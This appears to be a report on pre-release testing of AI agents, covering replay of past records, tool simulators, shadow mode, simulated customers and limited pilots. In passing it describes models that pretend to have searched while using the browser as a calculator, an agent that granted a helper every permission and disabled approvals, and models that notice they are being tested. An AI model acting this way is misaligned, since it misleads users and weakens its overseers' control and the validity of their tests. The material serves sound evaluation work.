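The largest miss concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This fault first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited a replay of that model's release and found that the audit would have revealed the fault before release, even though nobody had been looking for it. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common, but it shows that a replay can reveal unexpected faults.

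Estimating how often calculator hacking would happen was much harder. The replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled, to 35.2.

A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, or because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. With invented rates per 100,000, the calculation works like this:

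| Measurement | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in real use | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations | 12 |

The first two rows use the same model and the same kind of conversation, so the threefold difference must come from the test environment. The second and third rows share the environment, so the 1.2-fold difference comes from the conversations. The two errors partly cancel here, and the forecast of 12 is wrong by a factor of 2.5.

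In the real data, the environment caused most of the large errors. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was off by a factor of 21. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software that serves customers. They have since corrected this difference.

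Any company can run half of this check before it has a new system, by replaying its current system on that system's own records and comparing the error rate with the one it already knows. If the current claims agent misreads 2% of dates in real use but only 0.5% in the replay, something in the test setup is wrong, and a forecast for the new agent would be unreliable too.

Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one release to the next, which suggests replaying the newest records available. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. To test older material, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. A company without usable records could therefore still learn something by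 replaying someone else's.

Very rare failures are hard to find whichever records are replayed. OpenAI puts the detection limit of these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, though stratified sampling could lower it.

### Tools that testers can't replay

A conversation is easy to replay because the model needs only the text. An agent also needs its tools, and their responses depend on things outside the conversation. Suppose a procurement agent once asked how many motors were in the Leeds warehouse, and the trace recorded the answer. If the new agent asks about the Hull warehouse instead, the trace has no answer to give it. The testers can't look up the answer today, because the stock has changed. They also can't let an untested agent use the live system, where it might place real orders.

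Williams and colleagues worked on this problem with about 120,000 traces from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the company's own employees had used with GPT-5.4. They had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each task, while a separate model made up the tool responses. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

- **The original trace.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same response, and a similar call gets a plausible variation. The trace also allows the simulator to reproduce outages that occurred at the time.
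- **The code as it was at that moment.** The simulator can run a command in an isolated copy and return the actual result.
- **A database of other tool calls and their responses.** It shows the simulator what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

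This result may make the simulator look better than it is. The researchers improved both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still notice a difference. A response can also look realistic but be wrong. If the simulator reports 1,050 motors when there were 105, the judge can't detect the error, and the test itself contains a silent failure. Stronger evidence is that GPT-5.4, replayed on its own tasks, misbehaved about as often as it had in real use, though OpenAI says the rates were only just within the margin of error.

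The original trace is also least helpful where testers of cascades most need it. Williams and colleagues note that it is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path, and an agent that has made an unusual mistake is likely to take one. Restoring the outside world is also harder in most businesses than in programming. The researchers used only tasks for which they had the complete code, and programmers routinely store every past version of their code. Few companies could restore their order database, their inbox and a supplier's price list to the state they were in at a given minute.

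OpenAI has since used the method on a larger change. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 runs with Astra and 73 with Sol. The judge mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. Both counts come from the simulation, so they are stronger evidence about which model is safer for this kind of work than about how often either would do harm in practice.

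### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises one, the test will underestimate how often the model misbehaves with customers. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behaviour tests.

Williams and colleagues gave complete traces to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies recognised 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests, depending on the test. They mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with homework. They labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so the replays looked as natural as real use.

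Traditional tests had obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". A simulated company could easily have similar signs, such as customers who all write in perfect sentences or a supplier called "Test Vendor 3". Testers can ask a model to sort simulated traces from real ones and read its explanations to find out what to fix.

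The advantage of replay may be smaller for agents with tools. In the Astra replay, OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, and found them in 9.6% of Astra's runs, 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original traffic. The original work came from a mixture of models, so the comparison is imperfect, and OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative. When OpenAI excluded all tasks on which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This check would miss suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

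### Shadow mode

Records of past work are often tidier than the work was at the time. Shadow mode avoids this by using live inputs. The testers keep the system's outputs hidden from the staff and later compare them with what happened.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers call a shadow run a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model whose AUROC was 0.90 on past patients but 0.50 on live data from new ones, no better than guessing. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. The developers looked for changes in the data and sources of bias, and added further clinical information. The AUROC rose to 0.85 in the first silent trial and was 0.91 in a second. No patient received the wrong treatment because of the early version, since no doctor saw its output.

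A collapse like this is probably unusual, but smaller declines seem to be common. *DEPLOYR*, a system for running such models inside a hospital's records software, silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their scores were generally several percentage points lower than on past data. One suspected cause was that some information in the hospital's archive had not been available at the moment of prediction. An insurer's archive can create the same problem. The file on a closed claim includes the repair invoice, which may have arrived a week after the agent would have had to decide. The agent can read that invoice in a replay but not in shadow mode.

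The mix of cases can also change. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent deployment in a hospital in May and June 2020. The patient's condition worsened after 10.1% of 375 X-ray examinations, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. After such a shift, a model that works as before becomes less useful because a larger share of its alarms are false. Suppose it detects 80% of the patients who get worse and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. About two thirds of its alarms would be right at the earlier rate, but fewer than half at the new one. The same would happen to an agent that checks orders for mistakes if mistakes became half as common.

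Hiding a model's outputs from staff prevents those outputs from influencing the results they are compared with. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model for six months to predict how long children with heart conditions would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made predictions for 1,052 admissions. If doctors had seen a forecast of five days, they might have planned for a five-day stay and made the forecast come true.

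Shadow mode also works for software that supervises AI agents. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that looks for fabricated content in the output of a live agent system. On its first day in shadow, one of its rules mistook a star-rating field for suspicious repetition, because about ten content sources used the same field. In full operation, this false alarm would have come back every day and buried the real ones. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the program then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. By the formula for clean runs, alarms could still occur on as many as 11% of days. The run also can't show that the program would catch a real fabrication, because it never flagged one in that time, so testers have to plant some to find out.

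Shadow mode is also useful for agents that make forecasts, because in a replay a model may appear to predict events that it had already read about in its training data. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a group of agents that manage a share portfolio, and avoids this problem by recording every decision before anyone could know its result. Whenever the developers change an agent's instructions, they also replay recorded inputs to see which shares it would now add, drop or hold in different amounts. The replay quickly shows how a change affects the agent's decisions, but the developers need a longer period of live records to judge whether those decisions were good.

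### Where the chain breaks off

Replay and shadow mode are open-loop tests, so testers usually see only the beginning of a cascade. For example, in one run that OpenAI's monitor flagged in the Astra replay, an employee had asked for a helper that would look for failing code checks every hour, repair them, and merge the repairs once they met certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the chat, code and task systems, turned off approval of individual actions, and scheduled it to run. The testers had found a seed error, but the replay ended there, so they couldn't see what the helper would have done with those permissions over the following weeks.

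Replaying a longer process one step at a time doesn't solve the problem. If each new agent receives the old agents' recorded outputs, it never has to deal with another new agent's mistake. Passing each new agent's output on to the next helps, but only until the first reply from a customer or supplier.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns of a conversation, but in preliminary experiments this did not meaningfully improve their estimates, so they kept to a single response. That might be true of chat but not of a long workflow. Their graders judged one response at a time, and hateful text or an invented search result is visible in the response where it occurs, but the damage from a wrong order quantity appears only after other agents have acted on it. The study's figures also suggest that conversation history made a limited difference in chat, since replaying GPT-5.4 on its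 predecessor's conversations instead of its own changed the rates by a factor of 2.5 at most. An agent that has worked on a task for three weeks may have a very different history from its predecessor's, with different orders, stock and promises to customers. OpenAI lists longer simulations as a possible improvement.

Replay can still reveal something about how errors spread. Testers can take company records containing mistakes by the old system that someone noticed only later, cut each record just after the mistake, and see whether the new agent questions it or builds on it. If the agent questions 30 of 100 such mistakes, its estimated catch rate for real errors, as opposed to planted ones, is 30%. However, the new system's own errors may be subtler, and the agent may be worse at spotting them.

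In shadow mode, testers can feed some of the effects of agents' actions back to them by keeping separate records. The investing agents traded simulated money at live prices, so prices, timing and rejected orders were real, but their purchases could not push up share prices. The manufacturer could similarly enter its shadow agents' orders in a separate stock ledger. An order for 105,000 units' worth of materials would then be recorded as stock, and the planning agent would have to deal with the surplus in the following weeks. The ledger would still not show how the supplier would react.

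A shadow run also leaves out people's reactions. It can show whether a system is accurate, fast and compatible with the incoming data, but according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, it can't directly establish whether the system reduces pathologists' workload. *TRIAGE* recommends measuring separately how a system's outputs change the decisions of the people who see them, because staff may trust it too much or become numb to its alerts. In a business process, the clerk who approves large payments may be the last person who can stop a cascade. A shadow run can't show whether she would stop it, because she never sees the agent's request.

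Testers can learn more by combining replay with a closed-loop simulation. Replay finds errors that a new system actually makes, and the simulation continues the run from each one. Continuing each of Astra's 34 flagged runs twenty times would take only 680 runs, compared with 54,218 to simulate every task to the end. Testers should also continue a random sample of unflagged runs, because the first step of a cascade can look correct.

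## Where simulated work differs from real work

How an error spreads through a closed-loop simulation depends partly on how the simulated customers behave. Two research groups measured how simulated customers differ from real ones by having people play the customers instead.

### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used τ-bench, which simulates an online shop and an airline. They recruited 451 people in the United States, gave them the instructions that the user simulator normally receives, and had them chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2. They then had 31 models play the same customers in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. Three separate groups of people covered the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ.

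The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, completing up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the model with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail 22.2% of tasks, but it failed 36.4% with people. Four models trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

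### The User-Sim Index

The researchers summarise each simulator's likeness to people in the *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them measure behaviour: communication style, how customers give information, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react to errors. Each behaviour score is an average over several features. If a feature has the value M among simulated customers and H among people, its score is

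100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at five levels of task difficulty. The sixth compares a model's and a person's ratings of the same conversation.

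| Score | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

About two thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from style and ratings. Some style features, such as the use of dashes, probably have little effect on how errors spread. How customers react to errors matters far more, and on that measure the best simulator scores close to real customers. But the measure counts angry, accusing or redirecting phrases in all of a customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A simulated customer who complained at random and accepted every real error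 could still score well. The index is useful for rejecting a poor simulator, but a high score doesn't show that errors will spread in the simulation as they would in real use.

### How an easy customer changes an error's path

The behavioural differences matter for cascades because a customer is one of the places where an error can start, stop or change form.

People often typed fragments, and 29.0% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, returning an air purifier, the person took eight turns, while the simulated customer took three and confirmed the return in a full sentence with the item, order number and refund method. If the agent had opened the wrong order, those details would have contradicted it. A real customer who just typed "yes" would not have corrected the mistake.

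Simulated customers also gave their details earlier. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini, playing the customer, put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. This timing can affect which errors occur. For example, a customer might ask for a refund and mention that the card on file is closed only after the agent has sent the money there. The agent then has to recover that payment, and may issue a second one before the first comes back. This sequence doesn't occur if the customer mentions the closed card at the start.

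*ARGUS* (2026) found that, with the ordinary simulators it tested, between 48.1% and 60.6% of agents' successes came from conversations in which the simulated customer broke its own rules of behaviour. Many of these customers revealed key information too early or gave in when the agent struggled. The agent might have succeeded in some of these conversations anyway, so the figures don't measure the share of false successes.

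The models expressed too much doubt in some cases and too much certainty in others. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. A customer's doubt gives an agent a reason to look something up, but a real customer may state a wrong order number without hesitation. UserLM-8B, one of the models trained to imitate users, used phrases of certainty in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people. If the simulated customer always seems certain, testers will rarely see what the agent does when it has to guess missing information.

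Simulated and real customers also react differently when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent found a reservation that wasn't for the trip the customer had described. The human customer bluntly refused to go on and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, said it wasn't sure which reservation was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found. The simulated customer didn't provide the check that the real one did, so a simulation could show a cascade that a real customer would have stopped. It would also miss what an agent does under pressure from an angry customer, such as promising a refund that the policy forbids. An easygoing customer therefore raises the average success rate but can make a particular error path look more or less likely than it is.

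### Whether simulation is too easy or too hard

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used only the shop's tasks and an older agent, GPT-4o. They first ran all 115 tasks with four models playing the customer. The same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Other benchmarks show less variation. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent's two success measures had standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 across the different models that played the user. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also reports a small spread. Agreement among simulators suggests that the choice of model matters little, but it isn't evidence that any of them behaves like a person, because language models often share the same habits.

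To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels defined by the agent's success rate in five runs with a simulated customer (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer. With the American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. The simulation thus underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that most simulators inflated success overall.

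The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 18 tasks average 50% success in simulation by design, and the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, so simulation overestimated success in this study too, by about 5 points. The method also partly explains why simulation underestimated success on hard tasks. Where the simulated rate is 0%, any success with a person counts as an underestimate. And if the agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it has a one in six chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the hardest group. The overestimate at the 60% level is harder to explain this way. The agent averaged 67.8% over all 115 tasks with the same simulator, so chance would more likely have made those tasks look too hard than too easy.

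### Whose conversations the simulation resembles

The gap between simulated and real customers also depended on who the real customers were. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. Its last column shows the average difference between simulated and real success rates over the six difficulty levels, ignoring direction.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average difference from simulation |
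|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the actual overall success rate was almost exactly the simulated 50% because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. At a typical difficulty level, the simulation was wrong by 13 points. A company that checks only its overall success rate could therefore conclude that its simulation is accurate when it is wrong about most kinds of task.

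Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. Among those over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that group included only 22 vernacular speakers. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

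The rates of particular errors also varied. The agent took the right kind of action with a wrong detail, such as exchanging the wrong item, in 25.2% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English, 39.0% of those with vernacular speakers, and 32.2% of simulated conversations. Such an error can easily go unnoticed and start a cascade, and a simulation with one generic customer would not show that some customers face it much more often.

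Seshadri and colleagues also examined who caused 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone caused 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people. A developer working from the simulated failures would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on improving its ability to detect when a customer has misunderstood something.

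The people in both studies were playing a role, so neither study measured how customers behave when their own money is at stake. A real customer whose refund goes to the wrong account might call back three times, dispute the charge with the bank and create new records that other agents have to handle.

### Repairing the simulated customer

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it more realistic in some respects and less in others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human share of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, more than twice the human rate. The simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues limited their simulator's politeness, its results moved closer to those of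 vernacular speakers and the Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from those of the Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

Simulated users sound more natural when the model is trained for the role than when it is only given instructions. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model that relied on instructions alone, passed a test of naturalness in 10.2% of conversations. UserLM-2.0, a small model trained to play users, did far better and cost $0.11 per 100 valid conversations instead of $205.20. Real conversations still led it by 28.2% in naturalness.

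Testers also need a way to tell whether a repair has worked. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) injected ten kinds of fault into a simulated user, such as changing its goal, making it approve broken work, or making it favour one agent. They then checked whether published methods for grading simulators gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three methods detected five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work.

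The researchers' method detected all ten defects, though they had designed both the method and the defects. When they cut sessions short, the simulated users scored as more realistic in the method's comparison of groups, because the unaltered simulator talked for longer than real people do. A simulator can therefore match human averages because of a defect.

The best test of a simulation for studying cascades is whether it produces the same failures as real work, for the same reasons. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) proposes this standard and compares simulators with people on τ²-bench, where the agent's success rate with people was 61%. Different measures of fidelity favoured different simulators. An agent might fail 20 times in 100 with both real and simulated customers. If the real failures come from late corrections and the simulated ones from invented order numbers, the simulation is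 a poor guide to what needs fixing, even though the success rates match.

### What changing the customer leaves out

These studies replaced only the customer. The shop's database stayed clean, its policy was complete, and nobody else changed an order during the conversation. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues list five simplifications that limit what a simulation shows: testing one agent alone, giving agents fewer tools, using game-like scenarios, running only briefly, and supplying neatly structured inputs. They warn that the resulting blind spots compound. Such simplifications can easily leave out at least five features of ordinary business, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

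**Undocumented exceptions.** A manager may have promised a large customer by phone that it can return goods after the deadline. A simulation built from the written policy would mark an agent wrong for honouring that promise. TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* argues that such exceptions are one reason agents pass controlled tests and then fail in production, but gives no data. In a related result from the Carnegie Mellon study, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. The check may have rejected acceptable solutions that nobody had written down, or the customers may not have noticed that the database was wrong, which would make these silent failures. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

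Simulations built from company records can miss errors that staff fix informally. Suppose one supplier writes quantities in boxes instead of units, and a warehouse worker who knows this corrects each delivery note before entering it. The company's records then contain only correct quantities, so a simulation built from them won't include the supplier's mistake. If an agent takes over the worker's job, every note from that supplier becomes a seed error. This argument is based on how records are made, not on measurements. Asking the staff who do the work now what they routinely correct may be the easiest way to find such fixes.

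Experiments show that stale or conflicting records are a serious problem when they occur. In *AgentCheck*, agents coped much worse with plausible bad data than with tools that visibly failed. In the REPA experiments, false information that every agent read did far more damage than the same information given to one agent. Neither result shows how often a company's records are wrong. Testers can estimate that by checking a random sample of, say, 200 customer records against the original documents. They can then plant errors in the simulated database at the same rate.

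**Other systems changing at the same time.** An agent may check that one motor is left in stock and order it a minute later, after the web shop has sold it. Many simulations exclude this case on purpose. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank simulates customers for its support agents. A record that the agent reads twice should not change unless something in the conversation changed it. This makes failures easier to interpret, but it excludes cases like the motor. Policies also change. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service agent in production, measures each new version against the current policy, and its developers have not yet quantified how well a deployed version follows later revisions. Neither source measures how much harm results from leaving such changes out of simulations.

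After a year, a real customer account may hold two addresses, an unresolved dispute and a note from an agent that has since been replaced, whereas most simulated customers start with a new account. The best evidence that this history matters is the Vending-Bench run that collapsed after the agent lost track of a delivery. But a vending machine business has much simpler records than an insurer, so it is debatable how far this applies to larger businesses.

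Testers could add all of this to the simulation, but Reid and colleagues point out that as a simulation becomes more detailed, it can look more like a real workplace in general while becoming harder to match to a particular one. A simple model of the manufacturer's suppliers might need only a delivery time and a rate of late deliveries, which the company can look up. A detailed one might also need the chance that a supplier questions a large order, how quickly it replies, and what it does if nobody answers. The company probably has no records of this, because it has never placed an order ten times too large. The testers would have to guess, and the size of the simulated cascade could depend mostly on their guesses. They should rerun the simulation with several plausible values, and treat a result that appears with only one of them as an idea to check, not as a forecast.

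### What an imperfect simulation can still do

An imperfect simulation is still useful because it allows tests that are impractical or impossible in real work. Testers can give the same simulated customer to two versions of an agent, whereas a real customer would remember the first conversation. They can also make rare events happen in every run. If a supplier outage coincides with peak demand once every three years, a two-month pilot has only about a 5% chance of including one. Simulation is also fast. Nubank's developers generated 100 conversations in under ten minutes on average, and tested 29 configurations of an agent in more than 16,000 conversations without exposing customers to any of the configurations.

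A simulation may also rank designs correctly when its absolute failure rates are wrong. Suppose one design fails 4% of the time with real customers and another fails 6% of the time. If the simulated customers are so easy that both rates halve, the first design still has the lower rate, at 2% compared with 3%. The ranking holds as long as the simulation's bias affects both designs similarly. But suppose one design confirms every detail before acting and the other acts at once. Late corrections from customers hurt only the second design, so simulated customers who give every detail at the start could make the worse design look better.

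Nubank provides the most direct comparison of simulated and real work by business agents. Alcobaça and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that sells the simulator, compared four versions of a card-delivery agent that had already served customers. For each version, they scored 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for five kinds of failure. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Simulated and real scores correlated at 0.74.

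The simulation put five of the six possible pairs of versions in the right order, but with only four versions, a random ranking would do at least that well one time in six. The absolute failure scores were also off. The worst version scored 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production, so the simulation overstated failure in this case. Simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Only 22.4% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in the whole conversation, compared with 89.0% of real customers.

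A company that builds its own simple simulator could reject the version that would serve its customers best. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same background information and told it to play the customers, but without the commercial product's scenario planning. This simpler simulator ranked the best version worst.

Nubank then used the commercial simulator to choose candidates for live tests. A broader agent developed with the simulator raised the share of cases resolved without human support by 4.9 percentage points, and customers' willingness to recommend the service rose by 36.7 points on a scale from −100 to 100. In a second test, a new model that had done well in simulation raised that share by a further 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Both tests compared a chosen candidate with the system it was to replace, so they can't show whether Nubank had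 rejected a better candidate because of its simulation results.

Studies of websites suggest the same. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compared simulated users with the results of 55 past live tests of recommendation systems, and its simulator matched the real results more closely than earlier simulators did. *AgentA/B* (2025) reports that simulated shoppers on Amazon's website preferred the same design as real shoppers, but this was a single case, and browsing a shop is simpler than arguing about a refund.

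*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a ranking based on one fixed set of requests may not hold once the new system is live, because people change what they ask for when a system changes. For example, a better agent may attract harder questions. The paper derives a condition under which the fixed-request and live rankings agree, and recommends a live experiment wherever a company doesn't believe the condition holds.

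Many developers have not compared their simulations with real use. *CARE* calls its simulator a modelled world and says that nobody has yet measured how closely it matches production. The simulated failures in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) resemble users' most common complaints, but the paper leaves a formal comparison to future work.

Even Nubank's comparison covers only part of what someone testing how errors spread needs. It scored conversations, and its simulated tools returned invented results. Alcobaça and colleagues say that delays, lasting changes to records and side effects in other systems remained untested. A version could rank first for its conversations and still make the errors that do the most damage in the card factory a week later.

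Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then checking whether the ranking holds when people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For a workflow like the manufacturer's, those people should include the buyers and clerks who handle its orders, working with copies of real records. Their work would show which errors they catch, and they probably also know about exceptions and fixes that nobody has written down.

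## Limited pilots with real customers

In a pilot, real suppliers question odd orders and real customers change their minds, so testers no longer have to guess how they will react. But mistakes also have real consequences, so the company has to limit the harm the pilot can do, and each limit keeps some errors from appearing.

### Six ways to limit a pilot

Sending only a small share of cases to the new agents limits how many can go wrong, but not how much damage each one can do. In the supply chain example, a single forecast cost the manufacturer millions. Giving the agents 2% of forecasts would have made that loss less likely but no smaller, while a spending limit of $50,000 per order would have prevented most of it. The manufacturer would also need a limit on total spending, because an agent might split one large order into ten small ones.

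| Limit | What it contains | What the pilot can still reveal | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | Number of cases affected | Common errors of every kind | Rare errors and problems of volume |
| Type of customer | Harm to the most vulnerable customers | Complete cascades among the chosen customers | Errors that mostly affect other customers |
| Permissions | Kinds of damage | Attempts to do something forbidden | What the forbidden action would have caused |
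| Spending | Size of a loss | Errors in small orders, and orders that hit the limit | Consequences of large orders |
| Reversible actions only | Lasting damage | Errors up to the last reversible step | Errors in the irreversible step |
| Human approval | Errors that the reviewer catches | What the agent would have done, and how often the reviewer stops it | How the system works without a reviewer |

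The right combination depends on what the agents can do. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) suggests that a traffic limit may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents. For one that changes records or starts work in other systems, shadow mode or human approval may be more suitable. Legal guidance on Mondaq describes a procurement agent that may draft purchase orders below a certain amount but needs a person's approval to send them. Under this rule, testers would see every inflated order the agent drafted, but they wouldn't learn how the supplier reacts to one.

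Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent can get details wrong much more often with some groups of customers than with others, and a pilot limited to one kind of customer can miss such differences. Many companies would start with their own employees or with customers who have simple accounts, because mistakes there do the least harm. They should then add other groups before full release and check those groups' cases more closely at first.

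"Reversible" also needs a careful definition. An accountant can reverse a refund in the books, but the customer may already have spent the money, and nobody can unsend an email. Before the pilot starts, testers should carry out each supposedly reversible action on a copy of the system, undo it, and check other records for leftover changes.

### A canary release, step by step

Lonkar's proposal is for agents that rewrite their own instructions, but its rules for a canary release suit any new version. They are a design that Lonkar has not tried on a real agent. Combined with the measurements needed to find cascades, they lead to a procedure like this:

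1. The developers freeze the new version, including its model, instructions, tools and workflow. Neither they nor the agents may change it during the canary. If someone rewrites an instruction on the third day, the count of clean cases starts again, because the earlier cases tested something else.
2. The company writes down the limits, the measures and the conditions for passing before the first case. A change that affects payments gets tighter limits than a change of wording.
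3. A program assigns customers to the new or old version at random and keeps each case on one version from beginning to end. The old version's customers provide the comparison.
4. The testers measure what happens at each handoff.
5. They follow the same cases into later records, such as refunds, deliveries, stock counts and complaints.
6. They apply a stopping rule that they chose in advance.
7. A named person has the authority to stop the release without asking anyone, and a deputy covers nights and weekends.
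8. If the version fails, the staff carry out a rollback they have already rehearsed and repair the affected cases.

The fourth step is necessary because the final answer often looks normal. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that many failures are visible only in the trace, and that developers who inspect traces seldom turn what they learn into automatic checks. At an insurer, such a check might compare the amount in the claim with the amount at each later handoff. It is also useful to count the fields that go missing, the messages the next agent questions, and the cases a person corrects.

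The fifth step catches errors that every handoff check missed. For example, a conversation may look like a success because the customer thanks the agent for sending a new card, but two weeks later the customer calls to say it went to an old address.

Stopping rules can set off false alarms if testers check the results too often. Suppose they test each day's cases separately, using a statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over two weeks, a good version has a 51% chance of setting off at least one. Lonkar recommends either statistical methods designed for repeated checks or fixed limits.

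A fixed limit is easy to work out. If the old process makes errors in 1% of cases and the canary handles 200 cases a day, about two errors a day are normal. The testers could decide to stop on any day with seven or more. Over two weeks, this rule would wrongly stop a version as accurate as the old process about 6% of the time, and would stop a version with a 2% error rate about 80% of the time. It would stop a version with a 5% error rate on the first day almost 90% of the time. For the most serious errors, such as paying money into a stranger's account, one case should be enough to stop.

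Besides reinstalling the old instructions, the company may have to restore an earlier copy of the agents' memory, because the new version may have written wrong facts into it. Lonkar also stresses that restoring the software doesn't undo what the agents did outside it. The manufacturer could withdraw its new forecasting agent in a minute and still be bound by the freight contracts. Cases that are half finished during the rollback are another risk. If the new agent has approved a refund but not recorded it, the old agent may approve it again. A rehearsal should therefore include some unfinished cases, and staff should time how long the agents take to stop.

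### Exposure and detection

A smaller pilot harms fewer customers per day but takes longer to reveal a fault. The table shows this for a company that handles 10,000 cases a day, where a 2% pilot sends 200 of them to the new agents.

| Share of cases that the fault harms | Customers harmed per day in the pilot | Customers harmed per day at full release | Days of pilot for a 95% chance of at least one case |
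|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 100 | 1.5 |
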